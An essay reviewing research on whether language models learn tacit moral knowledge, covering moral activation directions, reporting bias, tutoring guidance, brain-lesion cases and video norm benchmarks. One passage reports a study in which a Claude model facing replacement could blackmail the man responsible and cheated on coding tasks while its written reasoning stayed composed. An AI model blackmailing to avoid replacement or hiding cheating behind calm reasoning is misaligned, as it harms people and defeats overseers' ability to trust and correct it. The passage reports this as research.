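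The six directions might have emotion in common rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are emotional as well as moral, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would separate the two. The results for dilemmas are also hard to interpret. One dilemma, about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, sets care against authority. On average, the two foundations in conflict accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, and they contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model represents the conflict itself before any verdict. But some of the rest is probably due to style, since the dilemmas read like short stories and the other sentences did not.

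A probe shows only that a classifier can find the information, whereas Davies requires the information to affect what the system does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested for such an effect in 14 models from four families. The researchers found directions for five moral foundations in all seven models that had only been pretrained, although some directions separated moral posts on Reddit from others only slightly better than chance. Later training strengthened the directions in some models and weakened them in others. The researchers then added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added.

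This is good evidence that the directions can influence a model's answers, but not that the model relies on them without intervention. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how models respond when the same event is described in different moral terms. They could detect the difference in a pretrained network, but it had a causal effect on the network's judgement only after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to do what users ask. Pretraining may therefore give a model a moral distinction that affects its answers only after later training.

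### Morals that the wording does not mark

The sentences in these experiments mostly described moral matters openly, but ordinary conversation is often less direct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition* that the words of a remark often don't indicate which moral concern is at stake. One of their examples is "some people are built that way", which could excuse a fault, insult a group or state a fact about bodies, depending on the question it answers. Models learn meaning from which words occur near one another, but the moral point of a remark depends on what people take it to imply. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) calls this problem the "pragmatic dilemma".

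Liu and colleagues tried writing out the missing steps. They fine-tuned small models to predict whether people would agree with a reply in a conversation. With all the training examples, the larger model's accuracy rose from 39% to 68% when the input also explained what the reply amounted to and which moral concern it upheld or violated. This gain probably overstates the benefit, because another model wrote the explanations after being given the correct judgement, and they may have revealed it.

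Training on next-word prediction can teach a model some of what people leave unsaid, because later text often depends on it. If a remark in a transcript is hurtful, the next line may be a curt reply or a change of subject, and a model will predict that line better if it has detected the hurt. The transcript provides no such signal when the person who was hurt answers politely and cries at home.

Another way to see what text leaves out is to compare it with what comes into people's heads. *Moral association graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) used a large survey in which people saw a word and replied with the first words they thought of. The method requires no training and scores a word by the share of these replies that appear on a list of 1,705 moral words. If 20 of 100 replies to "cigarette" were on the list, its score would be 0.2.

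Ramezani and Xu compared these scores with several text-based models. On moral norms from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the associations matched people's answers better than every model except GPT-4. They also averaged the scores of the words in short texts to try to predict which texts people had labelled as morally relevant. The table gives the correlations with the labels. Word2Vec is an older method that represents a word by the words that tend to appear around it.

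| Texts | Word associations | Word2Vec | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.475 | 0.522 | 0.375 |
| Tweets | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.209 |
| Short statements of social rules | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.187 |

The associations did slightly better than Word2Vec on two sets and worse on the third, which is weak evidence that text is a poor source of moral information. GPT-4's low scores may be due to the method, since scoring words one at a time removes context that language models use well. The individual words are more suggestive. For "cigarette", the associations included "dirty", "stink", "killer" and "evil", while Word2Vec's nearest neighbours were mostly brand names and other words for cigarettes. When asked why people might object to smoking, GPT-4 listed addiction, cancer and harm to others, but not the smell.

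### Whether anyone could write the learned rules down

Once somebody has counted the hundred letters, the rule they follow is easy to state. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that this is impossible for the most valuable things that models learn. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set of rules people can read completely describes what a language model does.
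2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that developers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules.
3. But expert systems are much less capable than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and whatever language models can do beyond expert systems is what rules cannot capture.

The third step is true of the expert systems that people built, but Cheng needs to show that no readable set of rules could do better. The history of expert systems can't show that, because the builders may just have written too few rules, or the wrong ones.

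Cheng also argues more directly from the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi* who guides his knife between the joints of an ox. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment earlier. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and claims that no set of separate rules can capture it. On this view, Collins was wrong to think that science could in principle describe bodily skills, and Cook Ding's knowledge would stay tacit even if he wrote a very long manual.

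People often use equations to describe continuously coupled things. Polanyi's rule for the bicycle relates speed, imbalance and the curve of the wheel, all of which vary continuously, and it fits on one line. As Cheng objects, formulas are also made of discrete symbols, but they can still describe a continuous relationship. Coupling does show that a list of if-then rules is often a very clumsy way to describe a skill.

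Cheng cites a theorem for a weaker and much more plausible claim, that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. McDowell would expect the same of a moral code. Such an explanation can still be right about most inputs, and Cheng agrees that partial explanations are worth having, particularly for safety. A developer who wants to know whether a model puts sympathy first because of the letterhead needs to explain only that habit, not everything the model can do.

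## Moral knowledge that people could write down but usually do not

The rule "sympathy before practical matters" is an example of relational tacit knowledge, since people could easily write it down but seldom do. Collins thinks people can make such knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". If much of ordinary decency is like this, a patient author could write much of it down. But the author would first have to find out why nobody has done so, because people may be keeping the knowledge secret or may never have noticed what they do, and the two cases call for different approaches.

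### Five reasons for leaving something unsaid

In his 2010 book, Collins gives five causes of relational tacit knowledge. He was thinking mostly of laboratories and other technical work, but each cause has moral counterparts.

- *Concealment.* A manager who has learned to dismiss people without humiliating them may not want to publish her method. An employee who had read it would hear a technique instead of concern.
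- *Pointing is easier than describing.* A mother who wants her son to see when teasing has gone too far can nod towards his sister and say, "Look at her face." A written description of that face would take a paragraph and might fit a sulk equally well.
- *Sheer volume.* A primary school teacher knows which of her thirty pupils like praise in front of the class, which would rather have a quiet word, and who shouldn't be asked about the weekend. She could write out any of this, but hardly all of it, and much would be out of date by next term.
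- *Wrong guesses about what the other person knows.* A man advises his new neighbour to take food to a bereaved family. He doesn't add that she should use a dish that nobody has to return, because it hasn't occurred to him that she might not know, and she doesn't know to ask.
- *Not realising that one knows it.* A foreman criticises people's work only while walking beside them, never across a desk. His apprentices pick up the habit, and neither he nor they have noticed it.

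Collins's earlier list, from 2000, illustrated the last cause with Stradivarius's varnish. The apprentices learned to use it, but it took some three centuries for people to recognise that its characteristics mattered. The list also classed a journal's lack of space as concealment, although an editor who cuts details for length is not hiding anything.

An interviewer who asks naive questions can correct wrong guesses, and more pages will help when there is too much material to fit. Neither helps much with the foreman, because he can't answer questions about a habit he doesn't know he has, and somebody would have to watch him at work to notice it.

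People may also benefit from calling their knowledge tacit. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) discusses how people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge strategically, in labour conflicts and to protect professional autonomy. Nurses, for example, might reasonably fear that a hospital with a complete written account of good bedside care would use it to hire cheaper staff. That fear would give them a reason to say no such account was possible, whether or not it was true.

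Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, recommends always specifying for whom and when a piece of knowledge is tacit or explicit. The advice about the dish is common knowledge among people who have been through a few funerals, but for the new neighbour it is tacit until someone mentions it. An author can't tell from the advice alone which readers need it.

### The unusual gets written down

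Writers tend to mention what they find unusual. Because of this *reporting bias*, how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. A local newspaper may report that a bus driver shut the doors on a pensioner, but it won't report the hundreds of drivers who waited for one to sit down.

The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people visit a bereaved colleague, and 990 of the visits go well. Half of the ten bad visits end up in writing, perhaps in an angry message to a friend or a letter to an advice column, compared with one in a hundred of the good ones. The texts then describe five bad visits and about ten good ones. Bad visits were 1% of what happened but are about a third of what people wrote. In general, if a share *p* of events go badly, and writers record bad events with probability *b* and good ones with probability *g*, then

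share of bad events in the text = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

These numbers are invented, but a language model learns to match the proportions in its training text, so a bias like this would skew its predictions of how such visits usually go. It would also have few descriptions of good visits to learn from.

Successful tact is particularly likely to go unrecorded, because it often works only if nobody notices it. For example, a host sees that a guest is about to ask a childless couple when they plan to start a family, and calls him into the kitchen to open a bottle. The couple never find out, and if the host wrote about it, she would risk causing the embarrassment she had prevented. If she had been too slow, people might have told the story of the guest's question for years.

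Written accounts often leave out effort too. When the Glasgow physicists learned to measure vibrations in sapphire from their Russian colleague, their leader told Collins that what they had learned "most of all was patience". They were used to accepting a result after a morning of similar readings, but the Russian physicist would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. A published measurement gives the value he finally reached. Another physicist said that people who didn't already know a helium-neon laser could work would never believe it, because lining one up took so long.

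A man who writes about how he made peace with his brother will probably describe the phone call that worked and leave out the two years of unanswered birthday cards that came before it. A reader whose own brother hangs up on his first call may then conclude that the advice was bad.

Some kinds of writing have the opposite bias. Eulogies leave out faults, and novelists describe small kindnesses at length because readers enjoy them. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Mr Knightley asks Harriet Smith to dance just after Mr Elton has snubbed her, and readers have learned from his example. But his kindness is memorable partly because of the snub, and Austen would have had less reason to describe a ball at which everyone had a partner.

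### What a letter contains that a manual does not

Reporting bias affects texts *about* how people behave more than it affects records of practice, which are texts that people produce in the course of acting. For example, a company's email archive may hold thousands of courteous refusals that nobody would have thought worth describing.

Stated guidance, such as a manual or a list of principles, contains a piece of know-how only if its author has noticed it, thinks the reader needs it and can put it into words. A letter can contain any know-how that affects what its author writes. Suppose a woman writing to a widow uses the husband's name, tells one story about him and asks nothing that requires an answer. A week later she might not be able to list these choices, or even know that she made them, but they are all on the page. A reader with twenty of her letters could find out what she always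 does and, by comparing letters to close friends with letters to colleagues, what she adjusts.

Records of this kind can surprise the people who made them. In *Troubling the Tacit* (2022), Amidon describes filming firefighters as they searched a building for victims in a training exercise. The crew remembered moving through the rooms continuously, but the video showed them stopping repeatedly, for 5 to 30 seconds at a time. They watched it without sound and could not explain why. When Amidon lined up the audio with the video, it showed that they stopped whenever the incident commander came on the radio. The crew then explained that they couldn't hear the radio while they were working. They had also guessed that the commander was about to send in a fresh crew to replace them, and had used the first pause to agree on a message reassuring him that they could finish the search.

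This was one crew in one exercise, but it illustrates unrecognised knowledge well. A manual the firefighters wrote from memory would have left out the pauses. The recording also needed some interpretation before they could use it, and half of it was not enough.

The main weakness of records is that they show what the author did but not which parts mattered. The diagram of the sapphire crystal had this fault, whereas a manual can at least include the instruction "keep the thread short". A condolence letter also leaves out what its author considered and rejected, and readers can't tell whether it helped unless somebody kept the widow's reply. Many of the best examples are never recorded, because people do much of their comforting in person, in places such as kitchens and car parks.

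Guidance and records therefore have different defects, and one might make up for the other's. A reader with enough records could look for what the skilled people have in common, then write that down as guidance. Until recently, this took a lot of human labour.

### An experiment with maths tutors

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave this job to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They used an existing collection of online maths lessons for children in the first five years of American primary school. Each item was the end of a conversation in which a child made a mistake, followed by the reply a novice tutor sent. The collection's creators had also asked expert tutors how they would have replied.

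In one conversation, a child was asked how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with 4 and eats 3, and the child answered 10. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, then suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the ones Mike ate.

The same researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they make such decisions and turned the answers into a three-step framework. The tutor works out what kind of error the child has made, such as a guess or a careless slip, then picks a strategy from a list and identifies the intention behind that strategy from another list. Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the experts' best effort to put their knowledge into words.

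GPT-4o wrote the competing guidance. For two versions, Cho and colleagues gave it 320 of the conversations, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. One version could have any number of steps, and the other had to have three, like the experts' framework. For a third version, GPT-4o got no conversations and had to rely on its training. They ran each version ten times.

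The first study tested whether the guidance improved a model's replies. GPT-4o answered children's mistakes in 122 conversations that had not been used to write the guidance. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores. They defined a useful reply as one that helps the child find the mistake instead of giving the answer.

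The second study tested whether the guidance helped people. Cho and colleagues recruited adults online who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to five groups, with 85 to 99 people in each after exclusions. Four groups received some form of guidance, and the fifth received none. Everyone saw three example conversations with expert replies, practised once, then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies too. The outcome was how far they fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake, averaged over usefulness and caring.

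| Guidance | Model's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Experts' framework, from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written by the model from conversations, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Written by the model from conversations, in any number of steps | 0.716 | −0.088 |

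The guidance that GPT-4o wrote freely from the conversations did best in both studies. The model's replies scored 0.246 points higher with it than with the experts' framework, and it narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points. Novices who used it scored slightly higher than the experts, though the uncertainty is too great to say that the two groups were equally good.

The clearest gain was in caring. Compared with the experts' framework, the guidance from conversations raised the caring score of the model's replies by 0.448 points and closed the novices' gap in caring by a further 0.818. Differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either study.

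The conversations seem to have mattered, because without them GPT-4o wrote guidance that did only about as well as the experts' framework. When it had just one to three conversations, its guidance led to unstable and fairly low scores. The scores rose and levelled off as it received more, which Cho and colleagues take as evidence that it was learning from the experts rather than copying their style.

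### Where the extra kindness came from

The eight steps in the guidance from conversations included beginning by acknowledging the child's effort, even if the answer was wrong, and ending with encouragement. In the experts' framework, "Encourage the student" was just one entry in the list of strategies. The guidance that GPT-4o wrote without conversations recommended a supportive tone only in the seventh and eighth of its nine steps, with no explanation of how to achieve it. Cho and colleagues found that about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try" when the novices had the guidance from conversations, compared with about 40% when they had this vaguer version.

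Part of the advice GPT-4o found in 320 conversations was to say something nice first. A beginner can follow this at once. It is good advice, though a child who hears "Great job" after every wrong answer may soon stop believing it. The experiment could not have detected this, because each novice replied to five different children, once each.

The experts could probably have put at least some of this into words. Their framework reads more like a form for classifying decisions than advice to a beginner, and interviews with four people are a small sample of what experts can articulate. They did mention encouragement, but perhaps thought it too obvious to emphasize. If so, they misjudged what novices know.

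The best evidence on this point comes from another comparison by Cho and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o two sets of general teaching tips that two American colleges had published for tutors and instructors in any subject. Neither set did significantly worse overall than the guidance from conversations, and one beat it on caring by 0.312 points. The guidance from conversations was more useful than either set, by 0.404 and 0.603 points. When GPT-4o wrote new guidance by searching all 420 conversations available for that purpose, instead of reading 320 at once, the new guidance beat both sets of tips overall, but still not on caring. People had therefore already written down how to correct a student kindly, but had written less well about how to do it while teaching a child to subtract.

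The scores need some caution because, in the first study, GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies and marked them. Even with no guidance, its replies scored within about 0.04 points of the experts', so either it was already an excellent tutor or its marking favoured its own style. Using Grok, a model from another company, as the marker gave similar results. Cho and colleagues also asked eight experienced tutors to rate 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. The tutors' ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79), but less well for usefulness (0.54). This makes the result on caring more credible, but only as a measure of whether replies seem kind to adults, because nobody asked the children.

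A full repeat of the first study used two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For both, the guidance from conversations again beat the experts' framework, but it was no longer significantly better than the guidance the models wrote without conversations. One explanation is that a stronger model has learned so much about teaching in pretraining that 320 more examples add little. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from its own guidance and did better with the experts' framework.

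The records also came only partly from real conversations. The novices had been talking to real children, but the experts wrote their replies afterwards, for researchers, and no child ever answered them. Tutoring is also only partly a moral activity. Correcting a child without discouraging her takes some kindness and restraint, but the stakes are low and the sum has a right answer. A doctor in the side room has to decide what to aim for as well as how to say it.

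### Once somebody has written it down

Cho and colleagues say that their results reaffirm Polanyi's slogan that we know more than we can tell. The results do suggest that experts know more than they told in four interviews. But what GPT-4o extracted was a list in plain English, which any of the experts could have read and most would probably have agreed with. This knowledge was therefore relational by Collins's definition. Thornton describes a general difficulty in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*: anyone who claims that people have tacit knowledge has to say what those people know, and saying it risks making it explicit.

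The experiment can't show whether the conversations also contained anything that couldn't be put into a list, because everyone who received guidance got written instructions. Researchers could test this by giving one model the eight steps and another the 320 conversations, then comparing their replies. If the second model did better however long and careful the list became, that would be evidence that the examples convey know-how that instructions don't. If a long enough list led to equally good replies, the knowledge was relational.

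It might catch up only slowly. The philosopher Charles Lowney, reviewing Collins's book in the Polanyi Society's journal, allows for tacit knowledge that can be made "inexhaustibly explicit", which presumably means that people can keep putting more of it into words without ever finishing. Someone could add to the eight steps that a tutor shouldn't praise a child's effort when the child was obviously guessing. Another tutor would point out that a frightened child who guesses has made an effort, and so on.

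Written guidance still has an advantage over the conversations, because people can argue with it. A head teacher who reads "begin by acknowledging the student's effort" can object that it will sound hollow by the third lesson, and strike it out. She could not have found that habit by skimming 320 transcripts, let alone by inspecting a model's parameters. For relational knowledge, then, developers can use records to find out what skilled people do and write guidance that other people can check, provided the records come from people worth imitating.

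People would have to keep writing this knowledge down, however. Collins and Thorne point out that although any given piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, new pieces keep appearing, and they usually spread by talk before anyone writes them down, as happened with the TEA laser's short lead. Manners change in the same way. When people first began leaving messages on the social media pages of friends who had died, nobody had written rules about whether to address the dead person or the family, or how soon was too soon. They learned from one another's mistakes, and a model trained on text from the year before could have drawn only on older customs.

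## Feeling, perception and the body in moral skill

A neighbour who feels little for a bereaved family can still bring them food in a dish they don't have to return. The doctor in the side room seems to need more. She notices the wife's face change just before the tears, and she may realise from her own discomfort that she has talked for too long. Much of this is somatic tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. Human readers bring their own bodies and feelings to a book, while a model trained only on text can draw on just what people wrote about theirs.

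### Knowing how to behave, and behaving badly

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down and near the middle of the front of the brain, can ruin people's conduct while leaving their intelligence intact. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) recounts the best-known modern case, a man whom researchers call E.V.R. He was prudent and responsible until he was 35, when an operation for a brain tumour damaged the region on both sides. After that he became too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His long marriage ended, he had a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and he finally had to move in with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as other people on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence and attention.

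In 1991 the neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They described social situations to him and asked him to think of possible responses, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. His answers were normal or better. He seems to have kept his analytical moral competence but lost much of his practical competence.

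Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When a healthy person considers an action that turned out badly before, her brain partly recreates the bodily state that went with that outcome, and this unpleasant signal steers her away before she has finished reasoning. E.V.R. could list the options, but none of them felt worse than the others.

The main evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run, and the wins and losses are too complicated to keep track of. Healthy players gradually learned to avoid the bad decks, and they began to sweat slightly just before choosing from one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand.

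Later research has complicated this account. Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also make people play the card game badly. Schneider and Koenigs point out that the hypothesis doesn't explain why these patients are often unusually angry or why some produce false memories. In moral dilemmas where someone could save several people by directly harming one, the patients approve of the harm more often than other people do, which suggests too little feeling. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which suggests too much feeling. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results. It also notes that patients played for real money but only had to say what somebody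 ought to do in the dilemmas.

It is also unclear whether these patients keep all their social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 of them with nine people who had damage higher up and further to the side, and with 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was significantly worse than the volunteers at interpreting emotions expressed without words. In other experiments that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients missed other people's embarrassment and thought of fewer workable ways to deal with problems such as an angry friend at a party. Saver and Damasio gave E.V.R. situations already described in words, so he may have done well partly because he didn't have to do the hardest part, which is working out what is happening.

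A short instruction reduced one of these deficits. Patients with ventromedial damage look less at the eyes when they judge people's expressions, and they recognised emotions better when experimenters told them to look there. At least part of the trouble was therefore where they directed their attention. An instruction such as "Look at her eyes" would fit on the doctor's card, but the experiment doesn't show that patients would remember to follow it in the middle of an argument at home.

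All of this evidence comes from very few people. Schneider and Koenigs map the brain damage of patients in eight studies, whose patient groups ranged from five to ten people. Tumours, strokes and head injuries also damage different neighbouring areas. Two teams disagreed about whether such patients feel regret, probably because one team's patients had damage extending further to the side.

### Damage in infancy

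E.V.R. had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation, but the two young adults whom Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described in 1999 had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle and the other had a tumour removed. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with devoted parents, and their siblings behaved normally. Both nevertheless lied and stole, could not hold down a job, and expressed no guilt.

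Unlike E.V.R., they also reasoned badly about moral questions. When Anderson's team gave them Kohlberg's dilemmas, they thought mostly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They suggested few ways to settle conflicts between people and often missed what the conflict was about. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) had already described two similar adults whose social and moral development had stopped at an immature stage. More recently, Iowa researchers compared people with early and late damage and found that the early group approved of worse, more self-serving acts. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* reports that one person in the early group thought it would be fine to lie on a CV or harm an annoying boss.

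One explanation is that children need certain feelings to learn morals in the first place. A child told off for snatching a toy usually feels bad, which helps her learn the lesson. If she feels nothing, she may hear the rule a hundred times and never take it in. People who lose those feelings as adults would still know the rules but be less inclined to follow them. This explanation would fit Anderson's two patients, who had received plenty of instruction, including in treatment programmes, with little result.

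The evidence for this is weaker than the striking case stories suggest. One of the two patients had damage on both sides of the brain and the other only on the right. Price and colleagues' patients came to doctors' attention because they behaved so badly, and someone with similar damage who grew up to be considerate might never have been studied. In a later group of seven people with early damage, Anderson's team found the full pattern in five, and one had no significant impairment.

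Even if children need feelings to learn morals, machines may not. Anderson and colleagues limited their claim to how people ordinarily acquire social knowledge, and suggested that other teaching methods might work despite the damage. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model after every wrong prediction, whether or not the model feels anything. The infant cases show that instruction can fail when people lack the usual means of learning from it, but they don't rule out other means.

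### What words convey about colour

Psychologists can test more directly how much language alone conveys about experience. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott looks for evidence of what people can know without sensory input. People born blind, for example, have never seen a colour but have heard others talk about colours all their lives.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth what animals look like. They largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to agree about colour too. The blind participants seem to have worked out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

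A follow-up experiment in 2021 found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood equally well how colour works. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to have the same colour, but not two cars, and gave much the same reasons as sighted people did. They had learned these general principles from conversation better than they had learned the colours of particular objects.

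Something similar may be true of grief. A person could learn from reading why a widow might laugh at a funeral, and when anger is likely to follow shock, and still be unable to recognise the expression on a particular widow's face. The comparison with language models is less exact, since blind people can touch and hear, and have had feelings of their own.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections, one based on 829 people and the other on 3,500. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others concerned how much people experience the thing a word names through sight or smell, or which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models agreed with people most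 on the non-sensory ratings, less on the sensory ones, and least on those about bodily action. Models that were also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

The models were old. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, lists them as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Fine-tuning may also close part of the gap without giving a model any senses. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) proposes it as an alternative to costly training on images and other media, and discusses earlier research in which fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings made a model much better at estimating the age at which people learn a word. If fine-tuning also works for smell and movement, some of what the models lacked was relational knowledge that people had never bothered to write down. But a model can correctly rate kneeling as using the legs without being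 able to kneel, and a person who gives accurate ratings may still move clumsily.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

E.V.R.'s case raises the question of whether a language model has internal states that do the job of the emotional responses he lost. In 2026 Anthropic researchers who study the inner workings of models looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories whose characters felt a particular emotion, recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and extracted a direction in that activity for each emotion. (Researchers have found moral directions in much the same way.) These directions became active in situations where a person might have the feeling. When a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, for example, activity rose along the direction for fear and fell along the one for calm.

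The researchers also changed these states to see how the model's behavior would change. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant, discovered that it was about to be replaced, and had information it could use to blackmail the man responsible. Strengthening the direction for desperation made blackmail more likely, and strengthening calm made it less likely. Strengthening desperation also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Sometimes its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while it cheated, so nobody could have detected the change from the text alone.

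Anthropic's researchers call these states "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. Because they extracted the directions from stories, the directions may represent what a desperate character does next. A model needs to represent this to predict fiction, and it could then apply the same representation to its own part in a conversation. Either way, training mostly on text had produced states that influence choices, roughly as Damasio thought bodily feelings do. But the influence was not always good. Desperation can also lead a person to do things she would be ashamed of when calm, and moral skill includes knowing which feelings to trust.

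### Judging what to do from a video

Most moral tests present a case to a model in words, so whoever wrote the case has already noticed what matters in it. Two video-based tests come closer to examining the trained perception that Hasselberger describes.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the wish to help conflicts with the need to keep a safe distance. The model chooses what the camera wearer should do next from five options, then chooses the best justification. The test has 1,853 questions, and a model gets credit in the table below only if both choices are right. Some models answered without seeing the scene, some read another model's description of it, and some saw frames from the video.

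| Model | Question only | Written description | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |
| People | – | – | 92.4% |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language is fundamentally limited in conveying things like visible emotion and the distance between people. The table partly supports this, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did much better with the frames. But an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions, and a good novelist might have conveyed far more. And o3-mini, which is trained to reason at length before answering, did slightly better with these descriptions than GPT-4o did with the video. The scores in the first column are low partly because Rezaei and colleagues deliberately removed questions that a model could answer without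 the video.

EgoNormia also examined 100 questions to see why models went wrong. Fewer than a quarter of the errors came from misperceiving the scene, and over 70% came from poor judgement about which norms applied or mattered most. This seems to count against the idea that perception is the main limitation, but EgoNormia would presumably count some failures to notice, in the sense that matters to Hasselberger, as errors of judgement. For example, a model might correctly identify a ladder, a man and a toddler but fail to see that the toddler is about to pull the ladder over.

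Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *NoRA* that people who reviewed EgoNormia's answers often disagreed with them, especially because the answers gave too little weight to safety and to coordinating with others. In one clip of somebody mowing a lawn, the preferred action was to rake up the clippings, although the person was in the middle of a strip and the obvious next step was to finish it. The model also chooses from a list, so it doesn't have to generate an action itself.

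NoRA therefore asks models to propose actions themselves and to link each one to visible facts and reasons. Annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes on each of 190 clips, writing out several reasonable actions with the facts and reasons behind them. A program then scores how well a model's answer matches theirs on actions (A), facts (F) and the links between them (S). The overall score for a clip is

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

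A model that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so it gains little from naming a sensible action for irrelevant reasons. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 0.385, among the 12 models Li and colleagues tested. Models were usually better at listing facts than at finding the annotators' actions, and they often failed to connect the right facts to the action they chose. In a clip of a badminton game, for instance, one model proposed serving the shuttlecock over the net when the camera wearer was holding it out for a nearby player to take.

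Li and colleagues asked three people what they would do next in 30 of the clips, and their answers matched the annotators' with an average score of only 0.257, so 0.385 should not be read as 38.5% of a competent adult's skill. GPT-5.2 scored 0.370 on a similar measure across all 190 clips. The comparison was not controlled, and a sensible action that the annotators hadn't thought of could get a low score. The annotators agreed much more about which actions were reasonable (0.81) than about which to choose (0.61).

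Both tests also leave out much of what a body contributes. The models receive still frames without sound, so they can't hear a voice tighten, and nobody in the video reacts to what they propose. NoRA's standard consists of facts and reasons that annotators wrote down after half an hour's thought. It could not easily include an action that a tactful person would take at once without being able to say why.

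### Whether building a machine counts as explaining the skill

If a later model could recognise a forced smile as reliably as an experienced doctor, Collins could say that nothing in the doctor's skill had ever been deeply hidden, since he counts building a machine as one way of making somatic knowledge explicit. He treats neural networks and bodily skills as mechanical processes because trainers shape both by a kind of conditioning, and because a network can run on an ordinary digital computer, which carries out one simple step at a time.

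Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, replies that a machine can perform a skill without making it explicit. In a neural network, many inputs combine into a result that none of them carries alone, much as Polanyi's clues combine into a face. The layers in between are too tangled for programmers to read, so building a network that recognises forced smiles reproduces the skill without explaining it. Lowney adds that reward makes a response more likely but does not dictate it. For example, a dog that has learned to sit on command still faces a difficult decision if a rabbit runs past.

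Lowney also argues that a complete physical description would leave something out. We could use physics to locate every part of a steam engine and still not know whether it works, because that depends on what the engine is for. Likewise, a trainee could study a record of every muscle movement in a doctor's face and still not know which movements had comforted anyone.

The first of these objections is the strongest. A model's parameters are a long string of numbers that one computer can copy to another, so in Collins's terms they look like explicit knowledge. But no trainee could learn to comfort a family by reading them. As with Polanyi's formula for the bicycle, it matters who the reader is. The example of the dog is less convincing, because a purely mechanical system could also have two opposing tendencies. Lowney wants to show that animal bodies have a kind of creativity that cannot be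 reduced to physics, which is a much larger claim than his point about explanation requires.

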